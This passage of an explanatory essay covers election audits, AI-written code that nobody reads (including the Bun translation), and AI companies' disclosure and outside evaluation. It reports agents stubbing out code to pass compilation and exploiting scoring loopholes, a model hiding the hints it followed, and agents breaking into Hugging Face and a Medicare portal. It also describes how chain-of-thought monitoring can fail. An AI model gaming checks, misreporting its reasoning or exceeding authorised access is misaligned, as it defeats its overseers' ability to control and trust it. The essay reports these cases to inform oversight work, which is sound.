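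4. People read each chosen ballot and update a running score, T, which starts at 1.
5. If T reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, they stop and confirm the winner. Otherwise they keep drawing, or give up sampling and count everything by hand.

For two candidates, a common formula for the score is:

T = (2p)ʷ × (2 − 2p)ˡ

Here p is the winner's reported share of the vote, w is the number of sampled ballots for the reported winner, and l is the number for the loser. The method, called BRAVO, adapts a test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

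Suppose the reported winner has 55% of the vote and the risk limit is 5%. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies T by 1.1, and each one for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The audit can stop when T reaches 20. If the first two ballots are for the winner and the third is for the loser, T goes to 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.089. If the audit reaches 600 ballots and 330 of them are for the winner, T is 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰, or about 20.2, and the audit can stop. With only 329 for the winner, T would be about 16.5 and sampling would continue.

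If the reported share is right, an audit needs an average of roughly ln 20 ÷ (0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9) ballots, which is 2.996 ÷ 0.00501, or about 600. An individual audit may need many more or many fewer.

The method works because T behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and, before each draw, bets a tenth of what she has, at even odds, that the ballot will be for the reported winner. If the election was a tie, every bet is fair, so gamblers who play this way still have £1 on average, however long they continue. If more than one in 20 of them reached £20 and stopped, the average would be above £1, which is impossible. A tie therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing the audit. If the reported winner lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is even smaller.

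The number of ballots depends heavily on the margin, as the same calculation shows for other results.

| Winner's share | Expected sample at a 5% risk limit |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 ballots |
| 55% | about 600 |
| 52% | about 3,750 |
| 51% | about 15,000 |

Halving the winner's lead roughly quadruples the number of ballots that must be checked. This number does not depend on how many votes were cast, so about 600 ballots would be enough for a large town or a whole country with the same 55% result. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) extends the mathematics to many other voting rules, including some where voters rank the candidates.

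### Audits in use

Colorado began regular statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017, and several other states, including Georgia and Rhode Island, have since put them into law. Some places rely on older checks, such as hand-counting a fixed 1% of precincts. A fixed share can be more than a landslide requires but too small to confirm the result of a close race.

Georgia's presidential result in 2020 was so close that officials counted about five million ballots by hand. They confirmed the winner and found several thousand ballots that counties had missed. Many of the losing candidate's supporters still did not accept the result, so the German Court may have been too hopeful about how much trust public checking creates.

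Checking individual ballots instead of whole batches can greatly reduce the work of an audit. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, according to Stark (2023). It counted whole batches of ballots and compared each count with the machine's total for that batch. Stark has designed a method that checks individual ballots even when the machines report only batch totals, and estimates that it would have needed about 1,300 cards.

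A sampled audit might not satisfy the German standard. A citizen with no special knowledge can watch people roll the dice and read the ballots, but may have to trust a statistician's word that 600 ballots are enough. A full hand count in public removes the need for that trust but takes more work. The Court did not decide which methods other than a paper record would comply.

An audit also checks only who won. Wagner reported that Diebold's touchscreens stored votes in the order they were cast, with the time of each. Anyone who noted when their neighbours voted could have used those records to work out how they voted. An audit could confirm a correct count without revealing this fault, so people had to examine the software or its records to find it. If an audit exposed a wrong count, engineers would also have to examine the software, because the paper votes would show the correct result but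 not the cause of the error.

### Where else the method could work

IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021), a guide for election officials around the world, lists verifiable paper records and a trustworthy audit trail among the prerequisites for these audits. Elections also have an outcome that people can count and a standard of correctness set in advance, which is that the candidate with the most valid votes wins. Few automated systems have all of these advantages.

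Some results can be checked without inspecting the program that produced them. If a program claims that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying the two numbers. Software that proves mathematical theorems can similarly write out each step for a much smaller, separate program to check.

Car emissions can be checked in nearly the same way as election results, because portable equipment supplies an independent measurement and the law sets the limit. But unlike a paper ballot, which stays the same when an auditor examines it, a Volkswagen could change its behaviour when it detected a test.

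Horizon's records could be judged by a clear standard, since a payment either happened or did not, but there was often no second record to compare them with. Better records would have helped subpostmasters, but checking only a sample of them would not have been enough. Election auditors can ignore a few misread ballots that don't change the winner, but every branch account, tax demand and benefit decision has to be right.

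There is no standard for judging whether an individual COMPAS score is correct. Researchers could compare thousands of scores with later arrests, but if a defendant rated high-risk stays out of trouble, that does not prove his score was wrong. Nothing comparable to a recount could show whether Loomis should have had an 8 or a 6. A language model's advice on a legal dispute can be checked only in part. A clerk can look up the cases it cites, but two good lawyers may disagree about whether the client should settle.

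## Software written by AI and not read by its owners

The owners of AI-written software can usually read all of its code, which is written in ordinary programming languages and stored on their own computers. Nobody keeps it from them the way Fujitsu kept its error log from subpostmasters. But many owners now leave much of the code unread, because AI agents write it faster than people can read it and it usually works.

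### How much code AI writes

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Merging code means adding it to the shared version that a company's products run on. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts only the merged lines it can attribute to Claude. The true share may be higher, because its records have gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

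Coding agents have also spread well beyond the AI companies. In a separate analysis, Anthropic reports that the share of projects showing activity by such agents on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

These figures do not show whether anyone read the code. Anthropic says that its engineers direct and review Claude's work, but that human review has become a bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also quotes a colleague of his, who posts as "roon" and recalls that people were still reading the code only one or one and a half model generations earlier.

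Two researchers' remarks can't show how common this is. *On Autopilot?* (2026) offers wider evidence from open-source projects, where people propose changes as "pull requests" that somebody else is supposed to check. In its data, most pull requests made with AI help closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members.

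### Translating Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must specify when to release each piece of memory. If they forget, the program slowly uses up the computer's memory, and if they release the same piece twice, the program may crash. Bun had many such bugs. Rust, another language, releases most memory automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) rejects many of the remaining mistakes.

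In May 2026 Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, and the AI use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so he was describing his employer's product.

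The change added more than a million lines. At the 100 lines an hour that Blaze and colleagues allowed for inspecting voting software, one engineer would need about 10,000 hours, or five working years, to read it once. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, which would take 13 hours to read at that rate. Sumner says he compared much of the Rust code with the original himself, but he relied mainly on other checks.

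The most important was Bun's own test suite. It is written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so it could test the new program as easily as the old one. On one version of Linux it ran 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. The agents kept repairing the Rust code until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were not being skipped.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and they turned the results into a guide. The agents then translated Bun file by file, keeping its structure, so a reviewer could check what a function should do by looking at the old version.

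Other agents did most of the reviewing. Each agent that wrote code had at least two reviewers, which could not see its reasoning and were told to look for reasons the code was wrong. One reviewer found a memory error in code that the compiler had accepted. The code handed a piece of memory to a software library to close later, then released the memory immediately. The library would have used the memory after Bun had released it, then released it a second time.

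Sumner spent much of the 11 days supervising the process. When he told the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the functions that would not compile with empty ones and added long comments to justify their workarounds. He changed the instructions for the reviewers, telling them to reject such code, and the problem stopped within hours.

### What the checks missed

Bun's team counted 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke because of it. The team has fixed them all, and two of them show the limits of different checks.

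Zig and Rust both let a programmer write a line that checks whether something is true. In one place, the agents translated Zig's `assert` as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which looked almost the same. But Rust removes a `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive, and this one contained a step the program needed, so the released version did not work even though the developers' debug version did. A person comparing the two files could easily have missed the error too.

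Reading might well have caught the other fault. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the translation cut the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. An agent had used a temporary number, labelled as a stand-in in the comment above it. The lower limit also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, a kind of error that comparing the two versions can't reveal because both contain it.

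Reviews by several agents may also be less independent than they look. Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of bugs. If a second misses a random 10%, only 1% will get past both. If both are copies of the same model and tend to miss the same bugs, up to 10% may still get through. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the review would have been a real improvement, but about two thirds would still have reached users.

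After the merge, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing the program, which means feeding it many variations of unusual input. By the time Sumner wrote his account, fuzzing had run Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. He also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, the old version ended up using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609.

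Anthropic has used the Rust version of Bun in Claude Code, its coding agent, since 17 June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). A few days after the merge, *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026) called the code "AI slop" and argued that Bun had lost most of its users' trust.

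The results so far look better than that critic feared, but a translation is an unusually easy case. Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust, because the structure is the same. His team therefore kept much of its understanding of Bun without reading every new line. A new feature has no old version to check it against, and the same agent may write both the code and the tests. If a shop promises refunds within 30 days and the agent takes this to mean working days, it can make the same mistake in both, and every test will pass.

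### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, unnamed in the paper, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

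| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

AI accounted for only part of the increase in output. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, and other things at the company changed in the same months. After allowing for those company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about 46%. They expect smaller gains at a typical firm because this company paid for unlimited AI use.

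Code review could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, while roughly nine times as many went through with no human review. Complacency is only partly to blame, since an engineer whose queue has doubled may want to read everything but not have time. Her managers, however, chose the target and could have hired more reviewers or slowed down.

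Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Whoever submitted an AI-written change was no more likely to follow it within two weeks with a bug fix to the same project than with a new feature. He et al. read these results as evidence against a sudden fall in quality.

The study cautions that merge rates mean little if reviewers have become more lenient, and that the share of reverts can fall simply because there are so many more new changes. It did not measure defects, service failures, how hard the code had become to maintain, or whether anyone understood it. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting it. Nobody at Fujitsu recognised the Dalmellington fault for more than five years, so the code that caused it would have looked fine by these measures.

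### Why automation weakens its supervisors

If unread code fails, somebody has to take over. "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on lost skills, describes industrial plants and aircraft where automation left human operators with two main jobs, watching that the system worked and taking control when it didn't.

Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking control is also difficult, because an operator who has watched a plant run itself for years may have become a beginner again. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and the job then takes more skill than it does on an ordinary day.

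Bainbridge saw that this problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first supervisors of an automated plant relied on what they had learned by running it themselves, but their successors would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the most spending on training.

Senior engineers at AI companies are in much the same position as those first supervisors, since they wrote code for years before agents did it for them. New recruits may never get that experience. Unlike pilots, programmers can often restore the previous version of a program while they look for a fault. They can also examine the code for days, although this helps only if they can still follow it.

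In a 2026 trial, the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how programming with AI affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but did not know a particular library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each person completed two tasks with the library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

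The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill reviewers of AI-written code need most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be chance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Shen and Tamkin's conclusion that "AI use impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities".

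Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed it the whole task, or kept asking it to fix their errors, averaged less than 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65% or more, close to the average of the group without AI. Each subgroup had only a few members. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

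The trial only partly supports Bainbridge, because it tested whether people learned something new in a single session, not whether experienced engineers lost skills they already had. Still, it suggests that a company can't assume its junior staff will learn to supervise AI by working with it.

### Nobody has ever understood a whole system

In *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (Surfing Complexity, 2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein argues that long before AI, people were building technology they did not fully understand. He retells a story from a 1994 book by Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT. When a sociologist told a conference that fewer than 20% of people knew how their telephone worked, Bucciarelli began to wonder whether he did. He could picture the diaphragm and coil that turn a voice into a current, but there was much more to a telephone than that.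 He wondered whether the sociologist knew how the network routed long-distance calls, removed echoes or let rival companies share it, how those companies raised their money, or what repair workers did at the top of a pole. Bucciarelli ended by asking whether anyone knew how their telephone worked.

Hochstein also notes that companies often ask programmers at job interviews what happens when you type a web address and press Enter. A good candidate can explain how the browser finds the right computer and requests the page. Hardly anyone could also explain how the key press interrupts the operating system, how the Wi-Fi signal encodes the request and how the transistors in the chip carry out the logic. One of Hochstein's former colleagues at Netflix used to keep asking until candidates reached the limit of their knowledge, to see whether they would admit it.

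Hochstein also cites the programmer Bruce Perens, who pointed out that many software developers have little idea how modern processors and operating systems work. Hochstein adds that these developers write useful programs even though their mental models are fundamentally wrong. He thinks knowledge of a complex technology is always partial. He accepts that building things without understanding how they work is dangerous and that AI will make this worse, but he thinks AI has proved too useful to go away and that its benefits exceed its risks.

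Hochstein is right about individuals, but a group of experts can still understand a large system between them. Suppose a company's software has 100 parts and each of its 20 engineers understands a different five. Nobody understands more than 5% of the system, but whichever part fails, one of the engineers understands it. Now suppose AI agents rewrite 30 of the parts and nobody reads the new code. If one of those 30 parts fails, the company has no engineer who understands it, even though the best-informed engineer may still understand five parts and little has changed by Hochstein's test.

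A comment under his post describes the older arrangement. In 1977 the commenter was on a team building a digital telephone switch that had to work with a century of older equipment. The programmers didn't understand the old signals, so the company lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day they went to his office and asked what happened next, and he thought about it or looked it up in his binders.

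Simon Wardley, another technology writer whom Hochstein discusses, replies similarly in the comments. He argues that an executive who never looks at code relies on managers and developers who do, so "comprehension still remains in the chain". Wardley fears that developers who use AI are delegating the comprehension as well.

This distinction is less sharp in practice, because plenty of old software has parts that nobody understands, from the office holiday-pay spreadsheet to much larger examples at banks. Wardley acknowledges such cases but says organisations can usually recover the understanding, with difficulty. Developers also stopped reading machine instructions long ago and trust a compiler to produce them. But a compiler follows fixed rules that its own developers understand, whereas an AI agent given the same request twice may write two different programs. AI-written code therefore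 adds to an existing intellectual debt, and how fast it does so may matter more than any difference in kind.

### Explanations on demand

Someone who inherits unread code can ask an AI tool to explain it. This is a strong reply to Wardley, because ordinary code, unlike a neural network's weights, sets out steps that people can follow. The tool could restore the missing understanding when somebody needs it, perhaps faster than an engineer could find someone like George. Many of Anthropic's staff also think that, compared with the code they write themselves, Claude's code is now about as easy for other engineers to understand and build on.

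Anthropic reports a case in which giving a software problem to an AI worked well. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found that an obscure debugging option caused the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a repair. The work took about two hours, compared with the two or three days the company would normally expect.

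The engineer could check that explanation by switching the option on and off. Many explanations of what code does can be tested this way, much as Felix Domke confirmed his reading of Volkswagen's firmware by driving the official test pattern. Explanations of why the code was written as it was are much harder to test. If a payment program waits 40 seconds before trying again, a tool may give the explanation that this protects the bank's server from overload, but the agent that wrote the program may have picked the number for no particular reason. Unless someone recorded the decision, the tool's explanation is a guess, and Wardley objects that such explanations merely sound plausible.

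Even a correct explanation helps only if somebody asks for it and can judge the answer. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did well on the quiz, while those who let it do the work could have asked for the same explanations but didn't. AI tools could therefore close much of the gap in understanding for people who use them to learn before anything fails, but they do much less for someone who first opens the code during an emergency.

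To make people look earlier, *Comprehension Audits* proposes that independent auditors choose a piece of work at an AI company and question those responsible for it, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles an oral exam. For every important aspect of the work, at least one person present would have to answer the questions themselves, using AI only to find and display material, not to analyse it or write answers. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they had filled the gaps in their understanding. When an expert left, the colleagues extending an important system would have about two months to learn what that person knew.

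The auditors would not need to question everyone. If the staff responsible for a quarter of all projects couldn't explain them, 17 audits chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If the share were only 5%, reaching the same chance would take 90 audits.

No AI company has yet adopted the scheme, and a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to stop a release over an engineer's poor answers. People might also prepare for the exam without understanding the work any better, although the auditors would give them little notice and ask follow-up questions. Auditing a script that someone runs once and deletes would be wasteful. The case is much stronger for code that trains a new model, because a flaw there can end up in the model itself, where it may be hard to detect and impossible to fix without training the model again. Even so, the auditors would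 not expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry already knows.

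## What AI companies disclose and withhold about their strongest models

A company that sells AI-written software can read the code but usually can't inspect the model that wrote it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely cited index of AI capability. Claude Fable 5.2 runs only on computers that Anthropic controls or rents. Customers send it text and get text back, and almost everything else they know about it comes from Anthropic. OpenAI and Google sell their most capable models in the same way.

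### What an outsider can get

| What an outsider might want | Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | Open-weight models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A general description | Usually a general description |
| Architecture (the network's design) | Little or nothing | Enough to run the model |
| Weights | No | Yes |
| Raw chain of thought | Usually a summary | Yes |
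| Test results | Long reports, mostly on the company's own tests | Benchmark scores, and anyone can run more tests |
| Incidents | Those the company finds and announces | Few, because the developer can't see most of the use |

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 but not those of Muse Spark, the stronger model that followed. OpenAI and Google have released weights only for smaller models.

Secrecy about architecture is fairly new. OpenAI described GPT-3's design in 2020 but withheld GPT-4's, as IEEE Spectrum reported.

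Companies publish much more about testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on training data, internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. But most public data on model safety still comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The tracker, from the start-up Gray Swan, shows how much an outsider can learn without special access. In one set of 25 scenarios, it measured how often models exploited a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Such tests can rank models but can't show what in a model's training produced the difference.

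### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have been grading these disclosures since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth a point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and energy; 30 cover the model itself, including its size and test results; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company reports misuse. Seven companies reported on themselves. The researchers compiled the evidence for the other six and gave companies a chance to clarify their practices.

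IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba fell in between, averaging 36. The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest AI companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
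|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The 17-point fall in the average score since 2024 overstates how much less companies disclose, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, all of which scored 32 or less. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The index also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

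Training data was among the weakest areas of disclosure. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score came from training on the answers. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

The scores need careful reading because every indicator counts equally, so a company earns as much for publishing its terms of use as for revealing how much data it used. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 among the models graded, and their makers have since replaced both. IBM's score of 95 was for Granite 3.3, which was never a frontier model. IBM has shown that a company can disclose nearly everything the indicators cover and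 stay in business, but it had less to lose by doing so than OpenAI would.

### Why users see only a summary of the reasoning

Most strong models write out a chain of thought before they answer. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the original text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the original for signs of misbehaviour.

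Hiding a model's raw reasoning from users can help the company monitor the model. Raw reasoning can contain offensive remarks, false starts and dangerous details that the final answer leaves out, so a company that displayed it would want to train the model to keep it presentable. But such training rewards how the reasoning looks, and a model could learn to write respectable reasoning while behaving just as badly as before. If only the company's monitors read the reasoning, the company has less reason to train the model this way.

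OpenAI now puts more weight on the risk that others will copy its models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another, and written reasoning is valuable for this because it includes steps missing from the answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since a copy can acquire the original's skill at hacking without its safeguards. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over such copying, and attributes some of the attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot, both Chinese developers. When OpenAI ran automated attacks on its own models, they extracted reasoning from an earlier request 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

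OpenAI's evidence that summaries prevent copying is weaker. The company trained two versions of the same student model on a stronger model's programming and defensive security work. One version saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw the summaries shown to ordinary users. The version that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after an initial round of training. After further training, it did better only with the largest amount of computing tested, and the version trained on summaries did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. Hiding the exact text may slow copiers down, but they can evidently learn a good deal from the summaries.

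Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that users pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what their agents are doing. He accepts that it isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A business can still log every file its agent opens and every command it runs. But if the agent deletes a database, the log will show this only after it happens, while the reasoning could have revealed the plan perhaps a minute earlier.

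### What the reasoning can and can't show

Current models do hard tasks better when they write down intermediate results, much as people do long division better on paper. A monitor, which may be a person or another program, can read those results before the model acts on them. For example, if an agent is told to fix a program that fails a test, and it writes that deleting the test would be quicker, the monitor can block the deletion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of oversight valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo noted.

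A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. Between one word and the next, a large model performs billions of calculations that don't appear in the text. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to follow a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. So a written plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

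OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledged that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Architecture affects how much of a model's work appears as text. Astra reportedly uses looped Transformers, a design that runs the same layers of the network several times, so the model can do more work without producing more text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. Outsiders would need to know a model's architecture to judge how much its written reasoning could leave out, but architecture is among the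 details companies guard most closely.

### Two incidents as tests of disclosure

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face could detect the break-in by itself, but the explanation was in OpenAI's records.

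OpenAI gave some of those records to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's report of 26 August described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. It seemed to METR that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers, whereas many accounts say only that they were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face could hardly have learned any of what METR reported from its own logs.

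METR's report partly answers Holz's complaint that nobody outside the companies could verify such incidents. But OpenAI chose to give METR access, and METR could examine only what it was given. METR is also investigating the cases in which Anthropic's models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

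In a second incident, in June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, a government health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after it happened. Until then, nobody outside the company could have complained about the delay unless the people running the portal had noticed the access themselves.

California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents, which is how the subpostmasters finally obtained Fujitsu's error log.

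### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of the content used to train their models, and keep technical documents that the European Commission can ask to see. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

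California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. They may black out trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They must tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

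The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face met neither test.

New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the Medicare case, if OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August, a report on 10 September would have met a 15-day deadline but missed a 72-hour one by a week. If OpenAI learned before 26 August, the report would have missed both. Whether either law would cover the incident is a separate question.

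Even when a company reports an incident promptly, the public may not see the report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and the Commission has to protect trade secrets in the documents it collects. This is reasonable, since a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. But people outside government then depend on officials to notice when a company's public account differs from its private one.

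### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, AI companies have let outsiders test their models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies have also closely controlled what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it saw the raw chain of thought under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post.

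In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or commercial rivals, so it will show that information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

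The terms for outside safety evaluators differ a good deal between Anthropic and OpenAI, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* show.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods |
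| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds as technically infeasible, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has authorised |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | Apollo reaches its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence it publishes |

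OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it makes the company look bad. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits it worked under, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". METR can similarly dispute a redaction at Anthropic without revealing what it covers. Without such disclosures, a reader of a favourable report can't tell whether the evaluators looked everywhere or only where the company let them.

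OpenAI's three other assessors are METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. On the published terms, that seems right, because an assessor who could speak only to approved staff would struggle to find out what the others were worried about.

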